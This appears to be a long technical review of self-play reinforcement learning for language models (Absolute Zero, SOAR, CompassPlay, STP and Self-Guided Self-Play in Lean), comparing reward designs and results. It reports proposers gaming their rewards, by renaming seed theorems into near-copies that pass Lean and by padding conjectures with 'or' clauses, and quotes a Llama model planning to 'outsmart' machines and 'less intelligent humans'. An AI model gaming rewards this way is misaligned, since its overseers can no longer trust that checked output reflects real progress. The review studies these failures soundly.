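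Valid tasks go into three buffers, one for each task type. Before training starts, the model fills them with its own programs. The only example Zhao and colleagues supplied was a function that returns its input unchanged, and they report that the model could have started without it. During training, each prompt for a new deduction or abduction task includes six tasks from the buffer, with an instruction to write something different. Induction tasks reuse programs from the other two buffers. If the proposer writes too few valid tasks to fill a batch, old tasks fill the rest. Every valid task stays in the buffer, whatever reward it earned.

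### What the two roles earn

The solver gets 1 for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format and −1 for a formatting error. To reward the proposer, Zhao and colleagues have the solver attempt each new task eight times. If s is the share of correct attempts, then

proposer's reward = 1 − s if 0 < s < 1, and 0 if s = 0 or s = 1

An invalid task earns −1.

| Correct attempts out of 8 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
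|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposer's reward | 0 | 0.875 | 0.75 | 0.625 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |

Tasks that the solver always or never gets right earn zero, which excludes tasks that give no training signal. Foster, Sims and colleagues (2025) prove in *LILO* that most existing reinforcement learning methods can't learn from such tasks. The formula doesn't quite match Zhao and colleagues' statement that tasks of "moderate difficulty" earn the most. It gives the highest reward to a task that the solver gets right once in eight attempts, and only 0.5 to a task it gets right half the time.

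Chance softens this preference for rare success, because a very hard task often produces no correct attempts at all. If the solver's true chance of success is p, the proposer's average reward is

(1 − p) − (1 − p)^8

The subtracted term is the probability that all eight attempts fail. This average peaks at about 0.65 when p is 26 percent, so the proposer gains most from tasks that the solver gets right about a quarter of the time. The average is 0.53 for a true solve rate of one in eight, 0.50 for one in two and 0.29 for one in twenty. With more attempts per task, the peak would move toward harder tasks.

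In *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning*, Chae, Alam and Rastogi (2025) tested a reward that peaks at a solve rate of one half, where GRPO-style updates are strongest. Final validation accuracy was 2 percent lower than with the original reward. They also sampled 800 deduction tasks from different stages of training and found that the later ones were harder, which is the reward's intended effect.

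The solver trains on only one answer per task, so GRPO would have no group to compare it with. Zhao and colleagues instead take the mean and standard deviation of rewards over all responses with the same role and task type, which gives six separate baselines. A correct abduction answer therefore counts for more when most abduction answers in the batch are wrong, even if its own task was easy.

### Results with 7-billion-parameter models

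The main experiments started from two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and its coding version, Qwen2.5-7B-Coder. Zhao and colleagues compared the trained models with ones that other groups had trained by reinforcement learning on existing problem sets. The coding score is the average of three benchmarks, the mathematics score is the average of six, and the overall score is the mean of the two.

| Model | Starting model | Problems supplied | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
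|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Qwen2.5-7B | – | 52.0 | 27.5 | 39.8 |
| SimpleRL-Zoo | Qwen2.5-7B | 8,500 (mathematics) | 54.0 | 38.5 | 46.3 |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 57,000 (mathematics and science) | 55.6 | 41.6 | 48.6 |
| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Untrained | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | – | 56.6 | 23.9 | 40.2 |
| AceCoder | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 22,000 (coding) | 60.0 | 28.5 | 44.3 |
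| Absolute Zero | Qwen2.5-7B-Coder | 0 | 61.6 | 39.1 | 50.4 |
| Untrained | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | – | 56.3 | 37.0 | 46.7 |
| CodeR1 | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12,000 (coding) | 61.3 | 33.5 | 47.4 |

In the paper's headline result, the coding version of Absolute Zero beats the best earlier model, Open-Reasoner-Zero, by 50.4 to 48.6 overall. But Open-Reasoner-Zero started from plain Qwen2.5-7B, and Absolute Zero scores 46.8 when it starts from the same model. Training on self-made tasks worked about as well as training on 8,500 supplied mathematics problems, but not as well as training on 57,000. This is still a strong result for a system that trained on no mathematics problems.

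Much of Absolute Zero's gain in mathematics from training on coding tasks may be ability that other kinds of training also bring out. Absolute Zero raised mathematics scores by 10.9 and 15.2 points, while six models trained on supplied coding problems gained an average of 0.65. But four of those six started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which had already had extensive further training and scored 37.0, only slightly below Absolute Zero's final scores of 38.4 and 39.1. AceCoder is a fairer comparison because it started from the same coding model, and it gained only 4.6 points. *Spurious Rewards* found large gains in mathematics from random rewards on another Qwen2.5 model, and Zhao and colleagues report no control with random rewards.

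Chae and colleagues repeated the pass@k test of Yue and colleagues on Absolute Zero models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters. The trained models solved more problems than the base models when given few attempts and fewer when given many, although the difference at many attempts was not statistically significant. Self-play may narrow the range of problems a model can solve less than training on a fixed set of problems does, but this test provides no evidence that self-play widens that range.

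### Larger models and a different family

Zhao and colleagues report that larger models gain more. The coding models improved by 5.7 points with 3 billion parameters, 10.2 with 7 billion and 13.2 with 14 billion, and the smallest stopped improving on the trained task types after about 200 steps. These figures overstate the trend, because the untrained 14-billion-parameter coding model scored only 20.2 in mathematics, less than the 7-billion-parameter one, so it had more room to improve. In the paper's detailed scores, the ordinary Qwen2.5 models gained about 7 points overall with 7 billion parameters and 8 with 14 billion.

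Llama-3.1-8B improved much less, from 16.0 to 19.2 overall. Training on supplied mathematics problems raised the same model's score to 20.5. The gain was also uneven, with accuracy on one of the three coding benchmarks falling from 53.7 to 50.8 percent.

The Llama model also produced what Zhao and colleagues call an "uh-oh moment". While planning a new task, it wrote that the aim was "to outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". They had prompted the model to write a program whose behaviour would be difficult for a "test subject" to work out, so the adversarial language isn't very surprising. They still take it as a reason to keep people overseeing such systems, since no one reviews the tasks that the model sets itself.

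### What "zero data" leaves out

"Zero data" means that nobody supplies problems or answers for the reinforcement learning. The system still depends on a good deal that people made:

- The base model has already learned Python, mathematics and the look of a programming puzzle from its training text. Without that knowledge, it couldn't write the first valid program.
- The executor knows what every Python program does. It supplies the correct answer to each task and rejects invalid ones.
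- Zhao and colleagues chose the three task types and wrote detailed prompts. These ask for programs that need many steps of reasoning and suggest trees, graphs, recursion, dynamic programming and other standard material from computer science courses.

The results depend heavily on the base model. The coding model started 3.6 points behind plain Qwen2.5-7B in mathematics and finished 0.7 ahead, while Llama, the weakest starting model, gained least. The executor also limits the method, because it can check what a program returns but not whether an argument in English is sound. Absolute Zero therefore can't set itself tasks such as written proofs.

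### Which parts matter

Zhao and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time, using plain Qwen2.5-7B.

| Version | Coding | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 55.2 | 38.4 | 46.8 |
| Proposer not trained | 54.8 | 36.0 | 45.4 |
| No earlier tasks in the proposer's prompt | 54.4 | 33.1 | 43.8 |
| No induction tasks | 54.2 | 33.3 | 43.8 |
| Deduction tasks only | 54.6 | 32.0 | 43.3 |

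Coding scores hardly change, so nearly all the evidence is in mathematics. The mathematics scores are noisy because each model answers each question once and two of the six benchmarks have only 30 questions. One more correct answer on either of these raises the mathematics average by about 0.6 points. The loss of 5 or 6 points without earlier tasks or without induction is probably real. The loss of 2.4 points from leaving the proposer untrained is less certain, because it is equivalent to about four answers on the 30-question benchmarks.

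Zhao and colleagues tried several additions that made no clear difference. They rewarded the proposer for complex code and for programs unlike the examples in its prompt. They also asked it to build new programs out of old ones, hoping the tasks would get steadily harder, but it often wrote a program that just called the old one and returned the result. When they filled the buffer with problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site, coding scores were higher at first, but this advantage later disappeared, and mathematics scores ended lower than with the model's own programs.

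### Does training the proposer help?

An untrained proposer was a handicap in the original Alice and Bob experiments. In a corridor of 25 positions, an Alice that moved at random helped Bob at first but later held Bob back, because it never set a task that required a long journey. A language model is a much better proposer at the start, because it can already write varied programs when asked, before any self-play training.

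*CompassPlay* (2026) tested the question again on Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, with its own benchmarks and 200 training steps. In the solver-only version, the model still proposes the tasks, and its weights still change as it learns to solve them, but it is not rewarded for proposing them. The table gives average accuracy over the last quarter of training, with the standard deviation between runs for versions that were trained three times.

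| Training | Runs | Coding | Mathematics | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 46.6 | 40.5 | – |
| Solver only | 1 | 55.0 | 48.0 | 70 |
| Absolute Zero's difficulty reward | 3 | 56.9 ± 0.7 | 47.7 ± 1.1 | 71 |
| CompassPlay's reward | 3 | 58.4 ± 0.2 | 50.4 ± 2.9 | 95 |

In *CompassPlay*, training only the solver matched Absolute Zero on mathematics and trailed it by 1.9 points on coding. Zhao and colleagues had found that Absolute Zero's advantage over solver-only training was larger in mathematics (2.4 points) than in coding (0.4 points). Each solver-only result in *CompassPlay* comes from a single run. Although the overall mathematics scores were tied, the solver-only model led by 5.4 points on MATH-500 and trailed by 6.2 on a set of 40 competition problems.

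In both experiments, most of the improvement doesn't depend on rewarding the proposer. In *CompassPlay*, training only the solver accounts for 8.4 of the 10.3 points gained in coding and all of the gain in mathematics. The executor and a capable, well-prompted model already supply useful tasks without that reward. Chae and colleagues call the proposer "the critical component for improvement", but the comparison with a frozen proposer in their main text measures how varied the model's output stays rather than its accuracy.

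One possible reason for the small benefit is that difficulty is a poor measure of usefulness. A task about reversing strings and a task about prime factors can have the same solve rate and earn the same reward, even if only one teaches the solver a skill it will need.

### Paying for measured improvement

A more direct reward depends on whether the solver improves after training on the proposed tasks. Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026) used this kind of reward in SOAR, the system they describe in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*. They wanted to help a model with problems too hard to give it any training signal, so they collected mathematics problems that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had failed in all 128 attempts. They trained on half of these problems and tested on the rest.

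The proposer, which they call the teacher, never sees these problems. It writes questions together with its own answers, and no program checks whether the answers are right. Each round works as follows:

1. The teacher writes 256 question-answer pairs, which the system divides into four sets of 64.
2. Four copies of the solver, or student, train on each set for ten short steps.
3. Each copy attempts 64 of the hard training problems. Its score minus the score of the student before training is the gain, and the average gain of the four copies is the reward for every question in the set.
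4. The system discards the trained copies. But if the average reward over the last three rounds exceeds 0.01, a student trained on the best set becomes the new starting point, and the system saves that set.

The teacher's reward signal is weak. A reward of 0.01 means that students solve an average of 0.64 more problems out of 64, so each set needs four students. All 64 questions in a set also share one reward, which gives the teacher no information about which questions helped.

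Sundaram and colleagues tested the saved questions by training fresh students on them together with the hard training problems. The table gives pass@32, in percent, on the hard test problems. HARP is a collection of American competition problems.

| Added to the hard training problems | MATH | HARP |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.6 ± 2.6 | 8.2 ± 1.0 |
| Questions from a teacher trained for difficulty | 14.1 ± 7.5 | 9.6 ± 2.1 |
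| Questions saved by SOAR | 18.9 ± 5.3 | 12.3 ± 2.0 |
| 128 real problems from MATH | 21.8 ± 0.9 | 11.9 ± 0.9 |
| All 6,750 MATH training problems | 22.0 ± 2.4 | 16.2 ± 0.4 |

The untrained model scored 7.5 percent rather than zero on the MATH test because some of these problems were very hard for it but not impossible, and had gone unsolved earlier by chance. Training on the hard problems alone barely helped, and allowing four times as many attempts at each one raised the MATH score only to 12.4 percent. SOAR's questions nearly doubled the MATH score and also helped on OlympiadBench, a third set of hard problems that played no part in the teacher's reward.

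The teacher trained for difficulty received a reward of 1 minus the solve rate, as in Absolute Zero. Its results varied widely, and the questions from one of three such teachers led to little or no progress. Its questions also became much more alike. The estimated number of distinct ideas in a set of 128 questions was 10.8, compared with 34.9 for the untrained teacher and 32 to 35 for teachers trained by SOAR. However, a question in this experiment could also look difficult because the teacher's answer was wrong, whereas the executor in Absolute Zero guarantees the answers. The comparison therefore doesn't show that a difficulty reward fails in Absolute Zero.

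Wrong answers did surprisingly little harm. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the answers as correct for only 32.8 percent of the questions saved by SOAR, compared with 55.5 percent of those from the difficulty-trained teachers. Sundaram and colleagues conclude that varied, coherent questions matter more than correct answers for a model that is stuck. This may hold only at the very start of learning, when almost any progress helps. The trained teacher was no better than the original model at solving the hard problems, so a model can learn to set useful exercises for problems it can't solve.

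The method takes a lot of compute. One SOAR run on a 3-billion-parameter model took 32 GPUs for 48 to 60 hours, or roughly 1,500 to 1,900 GPU-hours. A developer who has 128 suitable real problems could do at least as well on MATH without SOAR.

### Comparing gradients

CompassPlay estimates the benefit of a task without training on it. The gradient of a model's loss on a solution shows how changing each parameter would change the loss, which is lower when the model gives that solution a higher probability. Let g be the gradient for a proposed task with a verified solution, and let g_ref be the average gradient for a set of reference problems that represent what the solver should learn. If the solver took a small step of size η to get better at the proposed task, its loss on the reference problems would fall by about

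η · ⟨g, g_ref⟩

where ⟨g, g_ref⟩ is the inner product: multiply the two gradients parameter by parameter and add up the results. If the two gradients point in similar directions, practising the task should also help with the reference problems. The proposer's reward is the cosine of the angle between them:

reward = ⟨g, g_ref⟩ / (‖g‖ · ‖g_ref‖)

The cosine ranges from −1 to 1. Dividing by the lengths of the gradients prevents large gradients alone from raising the proposer's reward. Suppose a model had just two parameters and g_ref were (3, 4). A task with gradient (10, 0) has an inner product of 30 and a cosine of 0.6, while one with gradient (0.6, 0.8) has an inner product of 5 but a cosine of 1, because it points in the same direction as g_ref. In single runs, training with the cosine ended 2.3 points higher in coding and 3.0 points higher in mathematics than training with the inner product.

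In the coding experiments, CompassPlay kept the rest of Absolute Zero's method, including the rule that tasks solved in none or all of the eight attempts earn no such reward. The reference set was 32 problems from the MATH training set with worked solutions, which the proposer never saw. Average accuracy was 1.5 points higher in coding and 2.7 points higher in mathematics than with the difficulty reward. The mathematics gain is less reliable, because the three CompassPlay runs differed from one another in mathematics by about as much as the gain. The reward also steers the proposer toward tasks that help with mathematics problems, while the difficulty reward is not based on any such information, although *CompassPlay* counts mathematics as outside the training domain because all the tasks are about code. The system also no longer runs on zero data, since it uses 32 human-written solutions.

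Computing the gradients makes each step about a third slower. At an equal budget of 69 GPU-hours, CompassPlay led by 1.0 point in coding and 0.7 in mathematics, but at 40 GPU-hours it trailed in both. Some of its final advantage therefore comes from more computation.

*CompassPlay* also compared its reward with SOAR's. SOAR had no public code, so the researchers wrote their own version, which used 109 GPU-hours for only 20 rounds. It finished at 42.2 percent in coding and 33.2 percent in mathematics, both below the untrained model. This is weak evidence about SOAR itself, which normally runs for up to 200 rounds and which Sundaram and colleagues designed for problems at the edge of a model's ability. The new version also differed from the original in five ways, and the researchers ran it only once. The comparison does confirm that measuring improvement takes far more compute per round than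 estimating it.

### A proposer that copied its examples

The gradient reward failed when *CompassPlay* applied it to theorem proving in Lean. The solver had 3,323 target theorems to prove, and the proposer wrote additional ones for practice. The proposer received a seed, a theorem that the solver had already proved. The gradient for the seed's proof served as the reference because there was no outside reference set.

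The easiest way to match that gradient is to propose the seed again. By iteration 75, 96 percent of the eligible proposals were near-copies of their seeds. An audit at iteration 39 found that 77.5 percent were identical to the seed except for the names of theorems and variables. Renaming a theorem doesn't make it invalid, so Lean accepted their proofs, and checking them didn't reveal the copying. With the difficulty reward, copying fell below 1 percent by iteration 40, probably because copies of theorems the solver has already proved tend to be easy and so receive little reward. In the coding experiments, the proposer couldn't copy the reference problems because it never saw them.

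The researchers fixed this by multiplying the cosine by 1 − J, where J is the number of distinct tokens that the proposal and its seed share, divided by the number that appear in either. If they share 18 of 20 tokens, J is 0.9 and the proposer keeps a tenth of the reward, while an exact copy gets none. Copying then stayed below 0.5 percent from iteration 60 until the run ended at iteration 150.

With this correction, CompassPlay proved as many targets in 93 iterations as the difficulty reward did in 150, and used 40 percent fewer GPU-hours (2,787 instead of 4,652). The gain in theorems proved was much smaller, with 2,031 after 150 iterations compared with 2,010 for the difficulty reward. By then, progress was so slow that proving a few more theorems took many iterations. The researchers ran each method only once, so the gap of 21 theorems could be chance.

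Averaged over iterations 15 to 115, the version that copied its seeds had still proved 3.1 more targets than the version with the difficulty reward. The corrected version was 13.6 ahead, and a version rewarded for novelty alone, without the gradient, was 7.9 behind. If a proposer that mostly renames old theorems can keep up with one that writes new ones, the proposed theorems probably contributed little to these totals. The solver also attempted every unsolved target in each iteration, and may have learned mostly from those attempts.

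## Self-play in formal theorem proving

The near-copies in CompassPlay's Lean experiment passed the check because their proofs were correct. Lean checks whether a proof establishes the theorem as written, but not whether the theorem is interesting or means what its author intended. Worthless theorems are therefore a bigger problem than wrong proofs in self-play with Lean.

### What a Lean proof guarantees

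Lean represents a proposition as a type and a proof as a term of that type, as *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* explains. The kernel checks that the term has the right type, much as a compiler checks that a function returns the kind of value it declares. If it does, the conclusion follows from the premises. The premises may still contradict each other, as in a theorem about a number x that is both greater than 1 and less than 0. Any conclusion follows from contradictory premises, so this theorem is correct but applies to no number.

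A statement can also be unprovable. Many training statements for Lean come from autoformalization, in which a language model translates problems from English. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) used LeanWorkbook, a set of about 89,000 such translations. They checked by hand 20 statements that their system had failed to prove. Sixteen were accurate translations, but only seven of the 20 were provable, so at least nine accurate translations were unprovable. This can happen when the English problem leaves out an assumption.

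Theorems that a model invents have similar problems. In *LeanConjecturer*, Onda, Kasaura and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI's o3 write variations on the theorems in 40 files of Lean's mathematical library. It wrote 12,289 conjectures, of which Lean could parse 10,950. Of those, 4,130 were new, in that they didn't follow directly from a library theorem or an earlier conjecture. A standard automatic tactic proved 354 of these. The other 3,776 may be interesting, but some may be false.

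### STP: conjectures from proved theorems

STP (Self-play Theorem Prover) trains one language model as both proposer and solver, which Dong and Ma call the conjecturer and the prover. They designed it to fix a weakness of expert iteration, in which a model that has proved the easier theorems in a fixed set fails at nearly all its attempts on the rest and has little new to learn from. In an earlier expert-iteration project on LeanWorkbook, 98.5 percent of the computing power used to write proofs produced no correct ones.

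Dong and Ma first fine-tuned the model for both roles on Lean's library. For the proposer's role, they looked for a lemma and two later theorems in the same file whose proofs both use it. The model learned to write the second theorem when given the lemma and the first theorem with its proof. Self-play then ran in rounds:

1. The proposer receives a theorem that the solver has already proved, the proof, and a lemma from that proof. It writes a related conjecture.
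2. The solver makes 32 attempts at each conjecture and at each LeanWorkbook statement it hasn't yet proved. There are never more conjectures than unproved statements, so conjectures take up at most half of the attempts.
3. Lean checks the attempts. The solver trains on correct proofs from the last three rounds, except those of problems it now solves at least half the time.
4. The proposer trains on conjectures that the solver proved in at least one but no more than a quarter of its attempts, which means 1 to 8 successes out of 32.

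The conjectures in step 4 must pass two more filters. The solver's proof must use the lemma that the proposer received, which keeps the conjecture related to its source. Dong and Ma also divide the length of the shortest proof by the length of the conjecture and discard the 20% of conjectures with the lowest ratios, because a long statement with a very short proof is probably needlessly complicated.

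They then weight the remaining conjectures by topic. In early experiments, the proposer wrote mostly about algebraic manipulation, even when it started from number theory, partly because LeanWorkbook contains so many inequalities. To prevent this, they use each unproved statement in the dataset to add weight to the conjecture most similar to it, as measured by the model's internal representations. If many unproved statements are about number theory, conjectures about number theory get more weight in the proposer's training.

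In one of the paper's examples, the source theorem is that 1 + x² ≤ (1 + x)² for x between 0 and 1. The proposer generalized it to 1 + xⁿ ≤ (1 + x)²ⁿ for every whole number n ≥ 1, which is harder to prove but needs similar techniques. The proposer turned another source theorem, that n − 1 divides nᵏ − 1, into the conjecture that dividing xⁿ − 1 by x − 1 leaves a remainder of at most 1. The remainder is always 0, so the conjecture is true but oddly weak.

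The training data change from round to round, which can make training unstable. Dong and Ma therefore trained the final model from the base model, using the library examples and the correct proofs from the whole run. They used only problems with a solve rate of at most a quarter, and at most 16 proofs of each.

### What STP achieved

STP's main run started from DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, an open model for Lean, and generated 3.6 million conjectures and 241 million proofs over 48 rounds. It proved 28.5 percent of LeanWorkbook, compared with about 13 percent for the best earlier system, which used expert iteration. The two started from different models, but STP also stayed ahead of expert iteration when Dong and Ma ran both from the same model. If 7 in 20 of the remaining statements are provable, as in their sample, then about 53.5 percent of LeanWorkbook is provable, and STP proved a little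 over half of that.

The generated conjectures helped train the solver because it could prove many of them. Dong and Ma counted successes in a second experiment, which used Isabelle instead of Lean, when the solver had proved 11.4 percent of the dataset. Of 2.5 million attempts at the unproved statements, 131 succeeded, or about one in 19,000, whereas the solver proved at least 47 percent of the conjectures.

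The table gives the percentage of problems solved on miniF2F (high-school level) and ProofNet (university level).

| Model | miniF2F, 128 attempts | miniF2F, 3,200 attempts | ProofNet, 128 attempts | ProofNet, 3,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.4 | 53.3 | 15.9 | 21.0 |
| DeepSeek's version with reinforcement learning | 51.6 | 54.9 | 18.2 | 22.0 |
| STP, self-play on LeanWorkbook only | 57.2 | 61.1 | 18.0 | 23.1 |
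| STP, full run | 61.2 | 65.0 | 19.5 | 23.9 |
| STP, full run, conjectures left out of the final training | 58.3 | – | 17.4 | – |

In the full run, the model also practised on the validation problems of both benchmarks, and in the second half the weighting by topic strongly favoured conjectures similar to them. The run on LeanWorkbook alone is therefore a better measure of general improvement. It gained several points on miniF2F but did no better than DeepSeek's version on ProofNet with 128 attempts. The proofs of conjectures were useful training data in themselves, since leaving them out lowered scores by 2 to 3 points (last row). The scores are now far out of date. Onda and colleagues cite 88.9 percent on miniF2F for a later model, DeepSeek-Prover-V2.

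### Self-Guided Self-Play: conjectures for unsolved theorems

STP extends what the solver can already prove, in whatever direction the proposer takes. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (Bailey, Wen and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the theorems the solver can't prove. It argues that rewarding a proposer only for difficulty fails in long runs, because the proposer learns to write artificially complicated problems that teach the solver nothing useful.

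Self-Guided Self-Play (SGS) uses three copies of DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters: a proposer, a solver and a guide. The first two train separately, while the guide stays frozen. Each round works as follows:

1. For every target theorem that the solver has never proved, the proposer reads the theorem and writes a simpler one that should help to prove it.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at every target, solved or not, and eight at every new conjecture. Lean checks them.
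3. The guide reads each conjecture alongside its target and scores it for relevance and clarity.
4. The solver trains on its correct proofs of problems with a solve rate of at most one half. The proposer trains on a reward that combines the solve rate with the guide's score.

The proposer's reward is a product:

R = R_solve × R_guide

If s is the share of the eight attempts that succeed, R_solve is 1 − s. It is 0 if every attempt fails or if the conjecture is among the easiest 30 percent in the round. The guide gives 0 to 5 points for relevance, 0 to 4 for the complexity of the conclusion, and 1 for redundancy if some premises are unnecessary. Then

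R_guide = relevance + (2 − complexity) + (1 − redundancy)

with a minimum of 0. If complexity is 3 or 4, R_guide is 0 whatever the other scores are. The highest possible guide score is 5 + 2 + 1 = 8.

Suppose the proposer writes four conjectures, none of them among the easiest 30 percent and none with unnecessary premises.

| Conjecture | Proofs in 8 attempts | R_solve | Relevance | Complexity | R_guide | Reward |
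|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, a useful lemma | 2 | 0.75 | 4 | 1 | 6 | 4.5 |
| B, related, but with several unrelated "or" clauses | 1 | 0.875 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| C, clear but unrelated | 1 | 0.875 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 3.5 |
| D, an ideal lemma that is still too hard | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

Because the reward is a product, B and D receive zero despite scoring high on one factor. If the reward were based on difficulty alone, B would receive more than A. C shows a weakness of the formula, since a clear theorem unrelated to the target still receives more than three quarters of A's reward. Before each update, the system rescales the rewards so that the lowest in the round becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1.

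Copying the target, which spoiled CompassPlay's first attempt in Lean, earns little reward here. The guide should give a copy no points for relevance, and R_solve is positive only if the solver proves the copy.

The guide is less independent than the name "self-guidance" suggests. Although the same model does the scoring, people chose the criteria. Bailey and colleagues did a long test run, looked for flaws in the conjectures, and rewrote the guide's instructions to penalize them. They also had to fine-tune the guide on 2,048 examples from GPT-4.1 mini, because the original model gave its scores in a usable format only 54.7 percent of the time.

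### The run on 3,323 theorems

The targets came from Goedel-Pset-V1, a large set of autoformalized problems. Bailey and colleagues removed easy problems and tried to remove false ones. They had another prover try to prove the negation of every problem in Lean and dropped the problems where it succeeded, because a proof of the negation shows that the statement is false. They then drew 5,000 of the remaining problems at random and removed those that GPT-5 mini judged unprovable, which left 3,323. Neither step can catch every false statement, so even a perfect solver might not reach 100 percent.

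Progress is measured by the cumulative solve rate, the share of targets that the solver has proved at least once during the run. To estimate where each method would level off, Bailey and colleagues fitted this curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

C is the number of proof attempts so far, R₀ is the initial solve rate, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. At C = C_mid, the solver has made half the total gain, and B determines how sharply the curve rises around that point.

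The baseline was reinforcement learning on the targets alone, with the same solver training rule as SGS. Bailey and colleagues had chosen that rule as the best of three they compared. SGS had a fitted ceiling of 67.1 percent, 7 points higher than the baseline's, and passed the baseline's ceiling in fewer than 80 rounds. The baseline had proved 1,977 of the 3,323 theorems, or 59.5 percent, after 4 million attempts, so it was already close to its ceiling. SGS also overtook STP after about 1 million attempts.

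After 6.3 million attempts, the 7-billion-parameter solver had proved more of the theorems than the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-Prover-V2 did with four attempts at each. The comparison favors the small model because it trained on these theorems and made about 1,600 attempts at each over 200 rounds, and one success was enough for a theorem to count. Bailey and colleagues call the large model's score a yardstick. They did not test the trained solver on other theorems, so the result shows that self-play can help with a chosen set of problems, but not that the small model is the better prover in general.

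The baseline never solved 1,346 of the theorems. SGS made steady progress on these from the start and solved almost 10 percent of them, roughly 130, in 8 million attempts. The baseline's score on this set is zero by definition, and it had half as many attempts. A second run of the baseline would probably have solved a few by chance. The steady progress and higher ceiling of SGS are therefore better evidence of its advantage than the contrast between 10 percent and zero.

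Bailey and colleagues also looked at the last 300 theorems that SGS solved. As the solver got closer to proving one of them, more of the conjectures written for that theorem were suitable for training. This would happen if the conjectures were stepping stones, but it could also happen if the solver and the proposer were both just improving with time.

### Removing one part at a time

Bailey and colleagues repeated the run with parts of SGS removed or changed. Removing the target theorem hurt performance most. In this version, the proposer received a fixed request for a non-trivial theorem from any area of mathematics, and its reward depended only on the solve rate. It learned to write many theorems of suitable difficulty, but the solver proved no more targets than with reinforcement learning alone. This version also had no guide, but a version that dropped only the guide did far better, so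 most of the loss came from removing the targets.

Removing only the guide led to the collapse that Bailey and colleagues had predicted. After about 4 million attempts, the proposer began to write long conclusions with many clauses joined by "or". More than 80 percent of its conjectures came to have such conclusions, compared with less than 10 percent of the target theorems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the length of those in the targets. In round 195, for a target about the sides of a triangle, the full system's proposer wrote a version that assumed an order for the side lengths, which a proof by cases needs. Without the guide, the proposer wrote a convoluted string of alternatives for the same target.

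The solve-rate reward probably encourages "or" clauses because "A or B or C" is true if any one of them is true. The solver has to find a clause it can prove among several that it can't, so it succeeds occasionally, and statements that are solved occasionally earn the highest reward. The solver gains little from them beyond practice at picking the right clause. With the guide, the length of the statements and the share of "or" clauses stayed close to those of the targets, partly because the guide is instructed to give no reward for several unrelated "or" clauses.

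Although the collapse was dramatic, removing the guide lowered the fitted ceiling only from 67.1 percent to 65.5. Bailey and colleagues advise caution about differences below 1.1 points, because the fitted ceiling varied by about that much when they refitted the curve to random halves of the data. The gap of 1.6 points is only slightly larger, and the ceiling fell by as much when they left out the last 30 percent of the main run. Neither check measures how much a second training run would differ from the first. Still, the full system stayed ahead at every point in training, so the guide probably has a real but small benefit. The full system also had fewer solvable conjectures to train on, so their quality mattered more than their number.

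A simpler way to prevent collapse is to freeze the proposer. The solver then did better than with reinforcement learning alone but worse than with a trained proposer, even one without a guide. It soon mastered the kinds of theorem that the frozen proposer wrote, so fewer and fewer conjectures were hard enough to train on, and the method gradually became ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets.

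AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem prover, uses a fixed proposer. For very hard problems, a Gemini model writes variants, and AlphaProof trains on them before trying the original problem again. According to *Olympiad-Level Formal Mathematical Reasoning with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), it generates millions of variants. Together with a separate system for geometry, AlphaProof solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, which Nature Asia (2025) describes as equivalent to a silver medal. SGS wrote only one conjecture per unsolved theorem in each round. A fixed proposer may run out of useful problems much later if it is a stronger model and writes millions of variants, so the SGS experiment doesn't show that AlphaProof would gain from training its proposer.

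### When the solver loses variety

Finally, Bailey and colleagues replaced the solver's training rule with CISPO, a relative of GRPO that also compares each attempt with others at the same problem. With this change, SGS reached essentially the same ceiling as CISPO without self-play, so the conjectures brought no benefit.

The cause was a collapse in the solver's entropy, a measure of how varied its outputs are. If a solver writes almost the same proof every time, its eight attempts at a theorem nearly always succeed or fail together. If a solver has a 25 percent chance of proving a conjecture and its attempts are independent, the chance of a mixed result in eight attempts is about 90 percent. If the eight attempts are identical, that chance is zero, although the average success rate is the same. The proposer gets no reward when all the attempts succeed or all fail, so it has no signal to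 learn from.

The rule that worked discards any problem the solver gets right more than half the time and raises the probability of correct proofs of the rest, so the solver gets no reward for becoming more reliable on easy theorems. When the solver trained on the targets alone, its entropy still fell, though more slowly than with CISPO. In the full system, its entropy stayed stable. Bailey and colleagues suggest that a steady supply of new conjectures keeps the solver's output varied, which in turn keeps the proposer's reward informative. They think CISPO could also work with an added reward for variety or a penalty for drifting from the original model, but did not try either.

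They expect that a frozen guide won't be good enough for the hardest problems, because the kind of conjecture that helps will change as the solver improves. They propose training the guide to recognize conjectures that came shortly before the solver proved the corresponding target.

### Theorems as a graph

Chen and Li (2026), in *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, ask when self-play can keep expanding what a solver can prove. They treat every theorem as a point in a graph. An edge joins two theorems only if every solver of a given type has a similar chance of proving either one. Their argument rests on five assumptions:

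- The system starts with a supply of theorems whose proofs it knows.
- After training on enough proved theorems of some kind, the solver can prove nearly all theorems of that kind, each with probability at least p. The share of exceptions is at most ε.
- The solver's chances of proving two neighbouring theorems differ by at most p/2.
- The proposer can list the neighbours of any theorem.
- The graph is infinite and well connected, so that any finite group of theorems has many edges leading out of it.

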